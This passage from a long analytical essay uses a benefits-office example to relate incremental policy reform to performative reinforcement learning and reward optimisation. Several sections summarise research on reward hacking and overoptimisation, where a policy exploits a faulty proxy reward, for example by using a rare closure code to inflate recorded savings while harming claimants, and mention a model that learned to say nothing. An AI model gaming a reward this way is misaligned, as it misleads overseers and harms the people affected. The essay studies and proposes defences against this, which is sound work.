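| 39% | 16.8% | 40 | 31 |

Each step looks like an improvement when judged by the last observed error rate, but while the first helps, the next two do harm. The rate then overshoots 41% and ends up swinging between about 37% and 44%, because a fixed limit on each step caps the size of the swings but does not stop them.

A reformer who compares results before and after each step would do much better. Moving from 20% to 26% raises the gain from 37 to 40, so the reformer keeps the change. Moving to 33% lowers the gain to 37, so the reformer goes back to 26%. This requires no theory of how claimants behave. A reformer who followed Popper's advice to compare the prediction with the result would have noticed the problem even sooner, because the first step was supposed to add about nine and added about two.

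### Stable and optimal policies

Perdomo and three colleagues began the formal study of these effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which concerns models that make predictions. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to policies. Write V(π, π′) for the return of policy π in the environment that policy π′ brings about. Two kinds of policy then deserve separate names:

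- A policy π is stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every alternative π′. It is the best response to the environment it produces.
- A policy π is optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every alternative π′. Here each alternative counts in the environment that it would itself produce.

In the office, a rate of 41% is stable because 13.6% of claims contain errors at that rate, and three times 13.6% is about 41%. The optimal rate of 26% is not stable, because managers who looked only at the resulting error rate would want to go above 26%.

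Mandal and colleagues give a simpler example with two actions. When a policy takes the first action with probability θ, the first action's reward is ½ − εθ and the second's is ½ + εθ. Suppose the first action is a spot check, the second is payment without a check, and ε is 0.2. If the office checks a quarter of claims, a check is worth 0.45 and an unchecked payment 0.55, perhaps because the risk of a check keeps claimants honest. The average reward is 0.525. A manager who sees these figures will conclude that checks are a waste and stop them. The new policy is stable, but it lowers the average reward to 0.50.

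The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst can easily certify that a policy is stable using only the data it produces, but certifying that it is optimal requires knowing what every alternative would produce. This makes a bad stable policy hard to detect. An office at 41% could study its own records for years, using any of the methods for judging a change from existing files, and conclude that 41% was right.

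Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that an institution may want people to respond. Some American school districts predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can help those students and make the prediction wrong. The office's formula has a weakness because it counts only the errors that staff catch, so greater care by claimants registers as a loss. If the office also valued the errors that claimants no longer make, its best rate would be about 62%. The stable rate would still be 41%, because managers who take the error rate as fixed would reach the same answer. Re-optimising would then lead to too little checking instead of too much.

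### When repeated retraining settles

Choosing the best policy for the latest data, putting it into force and then repeating is known as repeated retraining. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set out the usual condition for it to converge:

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1.

Sensitivity is how much the data change when the policy changes. Smoothness is how much a change in the data shifts the slope of the objective, and curvature is how sharply the objective bends around its best point. For the office, ρ is 0.4 × 1 ÷ ⅓ = 1.2. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from 41% by 1.2, which is why the swings grow.

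A designer can increase the curvature by adding a penalty, a technique called regularisation. Mandal and colleagues subtract (λ/2) Σ *d*², where *d* is the policy's occupancy measure for each situation and action. This penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its actions evenly. If the office subtracts (λ/2)[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] from its gain per claim, retraining converges for any λ above about 0.03. With λ = 0.1, the rate settles at 43% and the gain is 24 per 1,000. This gain is lower than at the stable rate without a penalty, because the penalty pulls the office towards checking half of all claims.

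A penalty on distance from the original 20% would work better here, but only because 20% happens to be near the best rate.

The theorem that guarantees convergence asks for a much stronger penalty. With *S* situations, it requires

λ > 12*S*^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5*S*ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where ε_r and ε_p measure how sharply rewards and the chances of moving between situations respond to the policy. Applied to the office, with one situation and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about two million times what the office needs. The program would check half its claims whatever the records showed. Mandal and colleagues also prove that the policy reached by retraining, with a suitable λ, approaches the optimum as the environment's response weakens. That is reassuring for an office whose claimants barely react, which is also the office with the least need of the theorem.

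Their experiments simulate a learner that steers an actor across a grid. Other agents can override the actor's moves, and they adjust their behaviour to the learner's policy. Over 1,000 rounds, retraining failed to settle when the other agents responded too sharply or when λ was too small. When the learner took one gradient step per round instead of re-optimising fully, training converged if the steps were small and diverged if they were large. This supports the first half of the office's lesson, that bounded steps can stop oscillation.

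Farina and Perdomo prove that retraining can also settle without a limit on steps if the program uses all its past data. When the office's managers respond to the average of all error rates so far, the rate goes from 20% to 66%, then 38%, 40% and 41%. The swings disappear, but the rate still moves toward the same stable rate.

Some problems have no stable policy. Suppose claimants made errors only when the office checked half of claims or fewer. Managers who responded to the latest data would then alternate between extremes forever. Jumps like this occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating changes abruptly at the cut-off for extra help. They propose choosing at random among the policies tried so far. They prove that such a mixture can be stable however people respond, in the sense that no single alternative would have done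 better on the data the mixture produced.

This result only partly carries over to reinforcement learning, where a policy may also change which situations arise. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is locally stable if no change in decisions looks worthwhile when each situation is weighted by how often it arises under the policies in force. It is globally stable if no other policy would have done better on average in the environments those policies produced. An algorithm can reach local stability however the environment responds. But Mandal constructs a problem in which a locally stable mixture exists and every mixture misses global stability by a fixed amount. As in the toy office, this happens because an alternative policy would lead to different situations.

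Each retraining also requires a change of policy, which an office can make only a few times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, treat the number of changes as the main thing to minimize. Their example is a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Their method, which also aims for stability, needs a number of changes that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Leaving out constants, an office with one rate to set and a tolerance of one part in a thousand would need about seven changes, where earlier methods might need a thousand. The method repeatedly cuts the range of candidate policies in half, so it would hardly qualify as incremental reform.

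### Trying a little more and a little less

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, seek the policy that performs best once the environment has responded to it. Their algorithm tries pairs of policies, one slightly to each side of the current policy, and measures each in the environment it produces. For each pair, it divides the difference in results by the distance between the two policies. It then uses these figures to take a bounded step in the direction that improves results.

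For the office, this means trying 18% and 22% and waiting for claimants to respond to each. The gains are 35.6 and 38.6 per 1,000, so the slope at 20% is 0.073 per claim. Managers who assumed a fixed error rate would have calculated 0.153. At 33% the two methods give slopes with opposite signs, −0.074 from the paired trial and +0.058 from the fixed error rate. Chen and Huang's method is close to a formal version of the reformer's comparison of results before and after a step.

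They also show what the comparison costs. The error in the estimated slope is at most proportional to

*v*/δ + ln(*N*/η)/√*N* + δ,

where *v* is the error in measuring each policy's results, δ is the size of the trial change, *N* is the number of pairs and η is the accepted chance of failure. The first term matters most to a cautious reformer. If each gain could be wrong by 1 per 1,000, trials at 18% and 22% could put the slope wrong by 0.05, which still leaves it positive. With trials at 19% and 21% the possible error doubles to 0.10, more than the slope itself. Smaller trials need more precise measurements.

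Chen and Huang prove that the method reaches the optimum for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every situation arises often enough, and that the bonus is strong relative to the response. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the acceptable shortfall means evaluating about 16 times as many policies. In a simulation, where trying a policy takes only computer time, their program did better than repeated retraining.

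### Slow, noisy and confounded results

The reformer who stopped at 26% had an easy task because claimants responded at once, the office measured the gain exactly, and nothing else changed.

Suppose instead that claimants take months to adjust. In the first weeks after a move from 26% to 33%, errors stay at their old level, and the gain appears to rise from 40 to 47. A reformer who compares results at this point makes the same mistake as the managers who assumed a fixed error rate, and continues past the best rate.

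Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, study this case. In their model, each round's environment depends on the previous one as well as on the policy. They adapt a method called delayed retraining from Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, in which the program keeps each policy for *k* rounds before updating it. With exact knowledge of the environment, the delay is

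*k* = ln(*D*/δι) / ln(1/ε).

Here ε measures how strongly each environment depends on the previous one, and ι measures how strongly it depends on the policy. *D* is the largest possible change from one round to the next, and δ is the acceptable distance from the stable policy. The wait grows quickly as ε approaches 1.

The office can use the same reasoning. A move from 20% to 26% eventually lowers the error rate by 2.4 points. If the managers want the error rate to be within 0.3 points of its final value, they must wait until seven-eighths of the adjustment is complete. That takes three months if half of the remaining gap closes each month, and ten if only a fifth does.

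Rank and colleagues also propose using records from all *k* rounds, with more from the later ones. The more slowly people adjust, the more useful the earlier records are. In a simulated grid much like the one Mandal and colleagues used, this version settled faster than ordinary or delayed retraining. All three methods look for a stable policy, so the experiments measure how soon a program settles but not whether the resulting policy is good.

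Random variation is a larger obstacle for an office than for a simulator. The gains at 26% and 33% differ by only 2.4 per 1,000, so the office needs about 60,000 claims at each rate for the difference to be twice its standard error. At 10,000 claims a month, that takes six months at each rate, and allowing three months for claimants to adjust brings each step to nine months. Comparing 20% with 46% would need only about 900 claims at each rate, because the gain falls from 37 to 18 per 1,000. This supports running an occasional larger trial in a few places, provided that the office could repair any harm.

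Other changes can also mislead a reformer. Suppose employers start sending clearer payslips in the quarter when the office moves to 26%, and errors fall by a further two points. The gain drops to 34, so the reformer blames the checks and returns to 20%. The office can avoid this mistake by raising the rate in only some towns and comparing them with the rest, since the payslips affect both groups. The comparison is weaker if claimants in different towns talk to each other, or if they know that the trial will end in six months and see no reason to change their habits. Harrison's test about beliefs also applies to trials, because claimants may respond differently to a permanent rule.

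So comparing results before and after a step is defensible only if the office waits long enough for claimants to adjust. An office that changes its rate every quarter while claimants adjust slowly would learn little from the comparison and might do better to stay at 20%.

### How long to wait and what to monitor

The office should wait until claimants have largely adjusted, and then collect enough claims to detect the smallest difference that would change its decision. It can estimate the waiting time from monthly error rates after an earlier change, and calculate the collection time in advance. If the total is longer than the managers can accept, they should take fewer, larger steps, or stop.

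An average can appear to settle while some people are still responding to a new rule. Brown and colleagues consider groups that respond at different speeds because they acquire information and resources at different speeds. Suppose half of claimants have advisers and close 80% of the remaining gap between their current and eventual error rates each month, while the rest close 10%. In the third month, the average error rate moves by less than 6% of the total change, yet 37% of the change is still to come, nearly all of it among people without advisers.

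During the wait, the managers should monitor several things:

- the error rate among randomly chosen claims, by month and by group. If staff begin to choose claims that look suspicious, they should still check some at random, because errors among suspicious claims reveal little about how everyone else is responding.
- the net gain, compared with the prediction made before the step and with the gain at every earlier rate. An office at 41% that had kept its figures from 20% would know that it had gone too far.
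- the number of people who claim. A fall in errors may mean that people are taking more care, or that those with complicated earnings have given up.
- results in a few towns that stay at the old rate, for as long as the managers might still want to go back.

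## Deciding what counts as an improvement

The benefits office's best checking rate is 26% or about 62%, depending on whether its managers count the errors that claimants stop making. Neither more data about claimants nor a better algorithm would settle which rate to use, because the formal methods all start from a reward that somebody has already chosen.

### Learning what to value by choosing

Lindblom doubted that officials could settle their values before they chose a policy. Elections give them little guidance, since people may vote for a candidate whose foreign policy they dislike, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Citizens disagree about how much extra weight strong preferences should have. They also disagree about which things are ends, so one person may want a tax cut for its own sake while another wants it only as a means to full employment.

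Lindblom thought that people find out what they value partly by choosing. Someone who sets out to buy a car for transport may not think about its looks until they are comparing particular cars. Afterwards, they can best explain their preference by pointing to the car they bought and the ones they turned down. Officials likewise learn about their values by living with a policy, and Lindblom thought that in the long run policies shape objectives as much as the reverse. The office's managers might raise the rate to 26%, read the complaints, and discover that they care less about the length of the wait than about families who don't know why their money is late.

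This is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, in which a return adds up rewards under one fixed rule. If the managers revise the reward after every step, each step can be an improvement by the standard then in use, yet the tenth policy may not be better than the first by any single standard. They could raise the rate because they care about errors, then lower it because they care about waiting times, and count both changes as progress. Lindblom would call this learning, but an outsider might struggle to distinguish it from policy churn.

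Without an agreed objective, officials have to use Lindblom's other test of a good policy, which is whether people agree on the policy itself. Lindblom described three ways such agreement can arise. Values that clash in the abstract may not clash over a small change. Practical limits may lead people to reconsider what they want. Most importantly, people with conflicting values may want the same policy for different reasons, as when officials who disagree about objectives all support a sales tax.

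The finance ministry might support checking 25% of the office's claims because it saves money. A claimants' group might support it because families have to repay money they receive in error, and an early check spares them the debt. They can agree on 25% without deciding what a week of waiting is worth in pounds.

Lindblom added that if officials define their objectives by choosing between policies, a rational decision may be mainly one whose results they predicted accurately. The formal methods can then be used more modestly, to predict results. An office can use its records to predict waiting times and wrong payments at 25%, and let the parties decide whether they want that combination.

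### When agreement reflects power

Agreement is weak evidence that a policy is good if the people it harms could not refuse it. Managers, ministry officials and a software supplier might all agree, at a meeting with no claimants, to check 40% of claims. Even if a claimants' group attends, it may accept 40% only because the ministry has threatened to impose 60%. Its agreement then shows only that it prefers 40% to 60%, and it may still prefer 20%.

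Lindblom saw part of this problem when he wrote that officials often agree on a budget because they share an ideology or a prejudice, or have all missed an issue, rather than because they have scrutinised it thoroughly. He also relied on nearly every neglected interest having a watchdog. *Assessing incrementalism* finds that his theory assumed a strong consensus on values, which globalisation and "culture wars" have made untenable. Lindblom later argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in democratic politics.

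Requiring agreement also favours whoever gains from the present policy, because they can keep it by refusing every alternative. An outsider would therefore need to know who could have refused an agreement, and what would have happened if they had, to judge what it is worth.

Agreement still has one advantage over a written reward, because a party who can refuse a policy can object to a harm that nobody thought to list in advance.

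### How far closeness protects against a wrong reward

If nobody can write down the right reward, staying close to a trusted policy can limit the damage from a wrong one to some extent. Suppose the true value of each decision is between 0 and 100. If the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is at most 0.01 nats, the average value can fall by at most about 7 points, whatever reward the program optimizes. At 0.10 nats the limit is about 22 points. These figures follow from the link between KL divergence and total variation. They leave out effects on later decisions, such as growing queues, and they don't guarantee any improvement.

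Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens in practice in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then optimised language models against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. They called this overoptimisation. For one method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, they fitted the curve

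gain = α√*K* − β*K*,

where *K* is the divergence from the starting policy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 25 nats and is back to zero at 100.

They did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a normal distribution. The gain is at most

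σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, *M* is the number of comparisons that people have made between pairs of answers, and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget does not raise this ceiling, and the policy may overfit the proxy. If every answer is relevant, 1,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a million support about 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain by less than 40%.

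Their experiments fit this well. With 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score rose almost exactly in line with the square root of the logarithm of *M*, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. But in both the theory and the experiments, the comparisons are based on the true reward, sometimes with random noise. If the office asked only its managers to compare decisions, a million comparisons would show very accurately which decisions managers like, but not necessarily which are better.

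No single limit on divergence, measured in nats, is safe for every system. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training models without a reference policy in the objective. At similar divergences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters severely overoptimised, but models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

A more accurate proxy doesn't necessarily help either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the judges to train other models to write. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A larger judge, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, served as the gold standard, and they calculated ratings from its verdicts much as chess ratings are calculated from games. The reasoning judges were more accurate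 on a fixed test at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

In one case, an untrained reasoning judge scored 60% on the fixed test, and training raised this to 83%. The writer trained with the higher-scoring judge reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the writer trained with the untrained judge was at 542. The training objective weakly tied both writers to a frozen reference policy throughout. The two types of judge also differed in how Raychev and colleagues trained them, the gold standard was itself a model, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. But the results show why a fixed test can mislead, since it contains stories that people wrote, while the judge has to assess whatever the new writer produces.

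*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline at large divergences in methods that don't use a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, though the gains shrink each time. Of these remedies, retraining is the closest to Lindblom's cycle, because people judge the new policy's results before the program goes further.

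### A huge score for a tiny departure

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under some conditions a KL limit provides no useful protection at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. The error is heavy-tailed if

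e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* grows, for every *t* > 0.

In words, the chance of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the office's accounts contain a closure code that staff use for one claim in a million, and each use credits the office with £10,000 of savings that do not exist. If a program starts to use the code for 1% of claims, the divergence of the new policy from the old is

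0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

Recorded savings rise by about £100 per claim (1% of £10,000), while true savings do not rise. If the code also stops payments, one family in a hundred loses its income. The office limits the divergence of the old policy from the new. For this change, that divergence is only about 0.01 nats, roughly what the office allows in one quarter.

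Larger errors can require even less divergence from the old policy. Suppose the chance of an overstatement above £*x* is *x*^(−1.5), which gives one in a million at £10,000 and one in a billion at £1 million. Making the million-pound errors happen once in 10,000 claims also adds £100 per claim, but with a divergence of only 0.001 nats. If the chance were e^(−*x*) instead, adding £100 per claim through errors of either size would require about 100 nats. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are common enough that making them slightly more common adds very little divergence.

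Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy's scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, any real improvement these policies make over the reference shrinks to zero as the limit does. Replacing a limit on actions with one on occupancy, meaning the situations a policy leads to, does not remove this weakness.

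This result does not apply when the reward has an upper bound. If the office credits no claim with more than £500, using the code for 1% of claims adds at most £5 to the average. The result also fails when the reward is light-tailed. If the errors and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Even where the theorem applies, training may not find the bad policies that exist within the limit. Kwa and colleagues expect an ordinary fixed penalty to lead more often to a policy with a large score and a large divergence.

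They also tested two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. The best exploit they found by searching was so unlikely under the original language model that using it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But they think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, so light tails alone do not make a reward safe. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the teacher that learned to say nothing had a bounded reward, which cannot have heavy tails.

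A public office may be more exposed to distortion by a few large cases than these language models are, because it often counts money, and those cases can account for much of the total. Capping the credit for any one claim is a simple precaution, but with a cap of £500, a real fraud of £50,000 would count for no more than one of £500.

### Pessimistic reward models

Instead of limiting the policy, a designer can make the reward itself more cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first train a reward model on people's comparisons in the usual way. They then repeatedly let a policy pick the highest-scoring of several answers and adjust the reward model to reduce

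(score of the chosen answers − score of a reference policy's answers) + β × (error in predicting the recorded comparisons).

The first part lowers the scores of answers that look unusually good. The second prevents the model from lowering scores that the comparisons support. If nobody has compared a claim closed under the faulty code with another claim, the model can remove the £10,000 credit without fitting the records any worse.

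The method was tested on a model with 1 billion parameters that summarized online posts. A second language model compared each summary with one that a person had written. The percentages are how often the second model preferred the first model's summary.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Removing the penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward but helped with the pessimistic one, even though the resulting policy moved far from the reference (a divergence of 114, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary reward with the penalty). So distance alone did not make a policy bad. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward with a penalty, so in this test the pessimistic reward made the penalty unnecessary but improved little on it.

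The supporting theorem assumes that the model can represent the true reward, and it compares the result only with policies that the data cover well. Pessimism of this kind accounts for uncertainty about what people's recorded comparisons imply, but not for anything those people weren't asked about. If the staff who made the comparisons never considered how long families waited, a pessimistic model could fit their judgements perfectly and still give waiting time no weight.

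### Guardrails on several measures

The methods in *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) come closer to Lindblom's test because they keep outcomes separate instead of combining them into a single reward. A designer names one goal and several guardrails, which are other outcomes that must not get worse by more than a set amount. The paper's example is a company that wants its text messages to keep more users without spending much more on them.

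A method meets their definition of safety if

P(for some guardrail *j*, *V*ⱼ(new) < (1 + *w*ⱼ)*V*ⱼ(old)) ≤ α.

Here *V*ⱼ is the average result on guardrail *j*, α is the accepted chance of error, and *w*ⱼ is zero or negative and sets the loss the designer will tolerate. Suppose the office now pays 90% of honest claimants within two weeks. With *w* = 0, the new policy must at least match that rate, and with *w* = −0.02, the rate must be at least 88.2%. If no candidate passes every guardrail, the office keeps the old policy, which always meets the condition.

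Adding guardrails requires little extra data. In one of the paper's formulas, for a fixed list of candidates, the main part of the margin of error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates times the number of guardrails. With ten candidates and 95% confidence, going from one guardrail to four widens that part by about 12%. But each new guardrail is another chance for a candidate to fail. A candidate with an independent 80% chance of passing each guardrail has a 41% chance of passing all four and an 11% chance of passing all of them if there are ten.

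Cho and colleagues choose and test a policy on the same records. To keep the test valid, they limit how much the choice can depend on any one record. On real data about text messages, their method found acceptable policies up to 300% more often than other methods with the same guarantees.

Guardrails can give each party something like a veto, which is one important part of agreement among parties. The ministry can have a guardrail on wrong payments, the claimants' group one on waiting times, and the staff union one on overtime, without ever agreeing on how much a week of waiting is worth. A single reward with a KL penalty gives nobody a veto, so guardrails are a better match for what Lindblom describes.

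Guardrails still fall well short of real agreement. A party that gets no guardrail has no veto, so whoever writes the list has much of the power that critics of Lindblom worried about. Guardrails also leave out bargaining. The claimants' group might accept slightly longer waits in return for hardship payments, but a guardrail with *w* = 0 would rule out the proposal, and without bargaining the office would never learn that such a deal was possible. People can also change their minds when they see the results, but the guardrails stay the same until someone rewrites them.

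When a policy passes, the managers could therefore ask the parties about it rather than assume they agree. They could also show the parties the policies that narrowly failed, since a party may be willing to accept the loss in exchange for something else.

### Noticing that the measure and the aim have parted

A program's score usually keeps rising when it exploits a faulty reward, so the office again needs a blind comparison of old and new decisions. This time, the raters should include claimants' advisers as well as experienced staff. If ratings typically vary by about one point, a change of 0.2 points will be twice its standard error when raters judge 200 decisions from each policy. If the score rises while the ratings fall, the office has a reason to stop and go back to an earlier policy.

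The raters must see decisions made under the latest policy. The story judges did well on a fixed test, but the writers they then trained got worse. Similarly, staff who can spot bad handling in last year's files may miss a new kind of bad handling.

It is sometimes possible to predict the trouble before optimising at all. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with existing items that have a proxy score and at least two human ratings each. For a small divergence *d*, they estimate the gain in human ratings as

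*A*√*d* + *Bd*.

*A* is √2 times the correlation between scores and ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. *B* depends mainly on how people rate items with extreme scores. If scores are spread evenly around their average, *B* is negative when people rate the extreme items worse than ordinary ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a standard deviation of one point and *B* = −1, the predicted gain is 0.06 points at 0.01 nats and 0.12 at 0.10. Predicting from the correlation alone would give 0.22 at 0.10 nats, nearly twice as much.

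Across ratings of summaries, translations and stories, this formula predicted gains on new items better than the correlation term alone. Choi and colleagues checked it only up to 0.10 nats, and in a small training experiment the actual gain was about half the theoretical one. When *B* is negative, gains are starting to slow but will not necessarily reverse. Still, an office could make this calculation from a few hundred rated cases before changing anything, and a low *A* would indicate that the score was a poor guide.

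The managers should also check where a rise in the score comes from. In the closure-code example, 1% of claims produced the whole gain of £100 per claim, and sorting the claims by recorded savings would have put them at the top. If a few cases account for most of an improvement, someone should read those files before the office takes another step.

Ratings from staff and from claimants' advisers should stay separate. If both fall, the reward is probably wrong by both groups' standards, and the managers can look for the fault. If the staff's ratings rise while the advisers' fall, the two groups want different things, and averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement. The managers could then ask both groups to discuss the cases on which their ratings differ most before anyone agrees to the next change.

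## Drawing on knowledge that no record holds

Experienced staff can often recognise a good decision without being able to say why it is good. A policy that has worked for years may likewise contain knowledge that nobody can state. A reformer who changes only a little of the policy keeps most of that knowledge without having to understand it, and this is one of the best arguments for bounded steps.

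Suppose the benefits office's clerks choose which claims of one class to check, instead of picking at random. The managers want to try a new rule but don't know what the clerks look for. If they apply the new rule to one claim in 20 and leave the rest to the clerks, 95% of decisions still draw on everything the clerks know. This is Kakade and Langford's mixture of an old policy and a new one, and the managers can use it without modeling how the clerks decide.

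The protection depends on the clerks still making the decisions. A program that replaces them and stays close to their recorded decisions may lose their knowledge before it makes its first deliberate change.

### A large change that measures zero

Suppose the clerks see two kinds of claim, in equal numbers, under the same code. In the first, the claimant has just started with a new employer, and the clerks check 40% of these claims. In the second, the claimant has had the same second job for years, and the clerks check none of them. The files distinguish claims only by code, so they show that clerks check 20% of claims under this one.

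The managers now introduce a rule under which a computer picks 20% of all claims with this code at random. By the recorded information, the new policy is identical to the old one, and the KL divergence is zero in both directions. Yet the rule changes the treatment of every claimant. Someone who measured the change with the clerks' information would get these figures:

| Kind of claim | Old rate | New rate | Divergence of new from old | Divergence of old from new |
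|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employer | 40% | 20% | 0.09 nats | 0.10 nats |
| Long-standing second job | 0% | 20% | Infinite | 0.22 nats |

The office limits the divergence of the old policy from the new. Here that divergence averages 0.16 nats, which is 16 times what the office allows in a quarter.

The random rule also reduces the office's gain. As before, a check costs £30 and finding an error saves £120. Suppose half of the new-employer claims contain errors, but only 5% of the second-job claims do. For every 1,000 claims, the clerks make 200 checks and gain £6,000. Under the random rule, 100 checks of new-employer claims gain £3,000 and 100 checks of second-job claims lose £2,400, for a net gain of £600. The managers would have predicted no change, because their files show only that half of all checks find an error. If the office had applied the rule to just one claim in 20, it would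 still have gained £5,730.

The measurement error always runs in the same direction. As long as the mix of claims under a code stays the same,

D(new‖old), measured by code ≤ average of D(new‖old), measured separately for each kind of claim.

Because KL divergence is convex, merging different kinds of claim under one code can hide a change but can't create the appearance of one. A limit measured by code can therefore allow more change than it appears to.

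More files of the same sort would not help, since even a million would still show 20%. Even Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which requests help when credible explanations give different answers, would not do so here, because they would all give 20%. The office needs another column in its records, and somebody has to know which one to add. How to find out depends on the kind of knowledge that is missing.

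### Skill that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge, summed up in his phrase "we can know more than we can tell". His examples appear in Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. A witness who can't describe a face may still build a likeness by picking out matching noses, mouths and hairlines from a police kit of drawings. Paying attention to a skill can also disrupt it, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and falters. Polanyi held that an art nobody can specify in detail passes from master to apprentice by example.

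Scott's metis overlaps with this but is more local and includes things that people could write down if they tried. A ship's captain hands over to a harbour pilot because the pilot knows the sandbars, currents and traffic of that port. Scott also pointed to work-to-rule strikes, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and work slows dramatically. He took this as evidence that formal rules function only because people constantly depart from them.

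More data can supply some of this skill. A program doesn't need the clerks to explain how they decide if it has the same information they do. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial face-recognition system that turns each face into numbers nobody can interpret, then matches them against stored ones. Language models also learn largely from examples, much as Polanyi's apprentices do. In the office, a model that read the payslips attached to each claim could probably tell new employers from second jobs without any code. So a machine may be able to learn a skill that people can't put into words.

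But a program can learn a skill without making it explicit. Chuma and colleagues argue that the tacit part moves rather than disappears. In AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, a trained network suggests steps and an exact checker tests the proof. What the network has learned about which steps are promising remains in numerical weights that nobody can put into words. The paper also promotes the researchers' own computer memory, but this point does not depend on it. An office that trained a program on its clerks' decisions would likewise be unable to read what the program had learned, and it would have no exact checker to catch the mistakes.

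The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because nobody asked. Somatic knowledge depends on having a body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in its life. Collins doubts that machines can acquire this kind, because they do not take part.

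This doubt is weakest for conventions that are common in the text that language models learn from, since models follow many of these well. It is stronger for one office's current informal agreements. After a local factory closes, clerks might agree over lunch to be lenient about late forms from its former workers. No document would mention the agreement, and it might lapse by spring. A model would learn of it only if somebody included the model in the conversation or told it afterwards.

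Relying on a program for a task can also weaken people's skill at it. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After a few months of routine AI assistance, the doctors working without it detected fewer adenomas, which can become cancerous, than they had before. If the office's clerks stopped choosing claims for several years, the managers could restore the old rule in a day, but the clerks might not regain their old skill.

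### Facts that are scattered and soon out of date

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts a central planner would need are scattered among everyone in the economy, and that many soon go out of date. People can often state these facts easily. For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week.

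Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other respects. A particular decision may depend on those differences. The office's shared code also lumps different things together, as did the Hamlet scores when they reduced 169 indicators to a single digit.

He also warned that steady totals can depend on constant adjustment. Suppose clerks check 10% of claims in an ordinary week and 30% after a large employer changes its payroll software. The rate for each year might still be a steady 20%. A rule that fixed the rate at 20% every week would give the same yearly figure but prevent clerks from adjusting to events like the software change.

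More data would help here, and an office can collect far more than a planner could in 1945. Employers could send payroll figures every day. But if a payroll fault lasts three weeks and the managers revise the rules every quarter, the information will arrive too late to help with the affected claims, though it can still go in the report.

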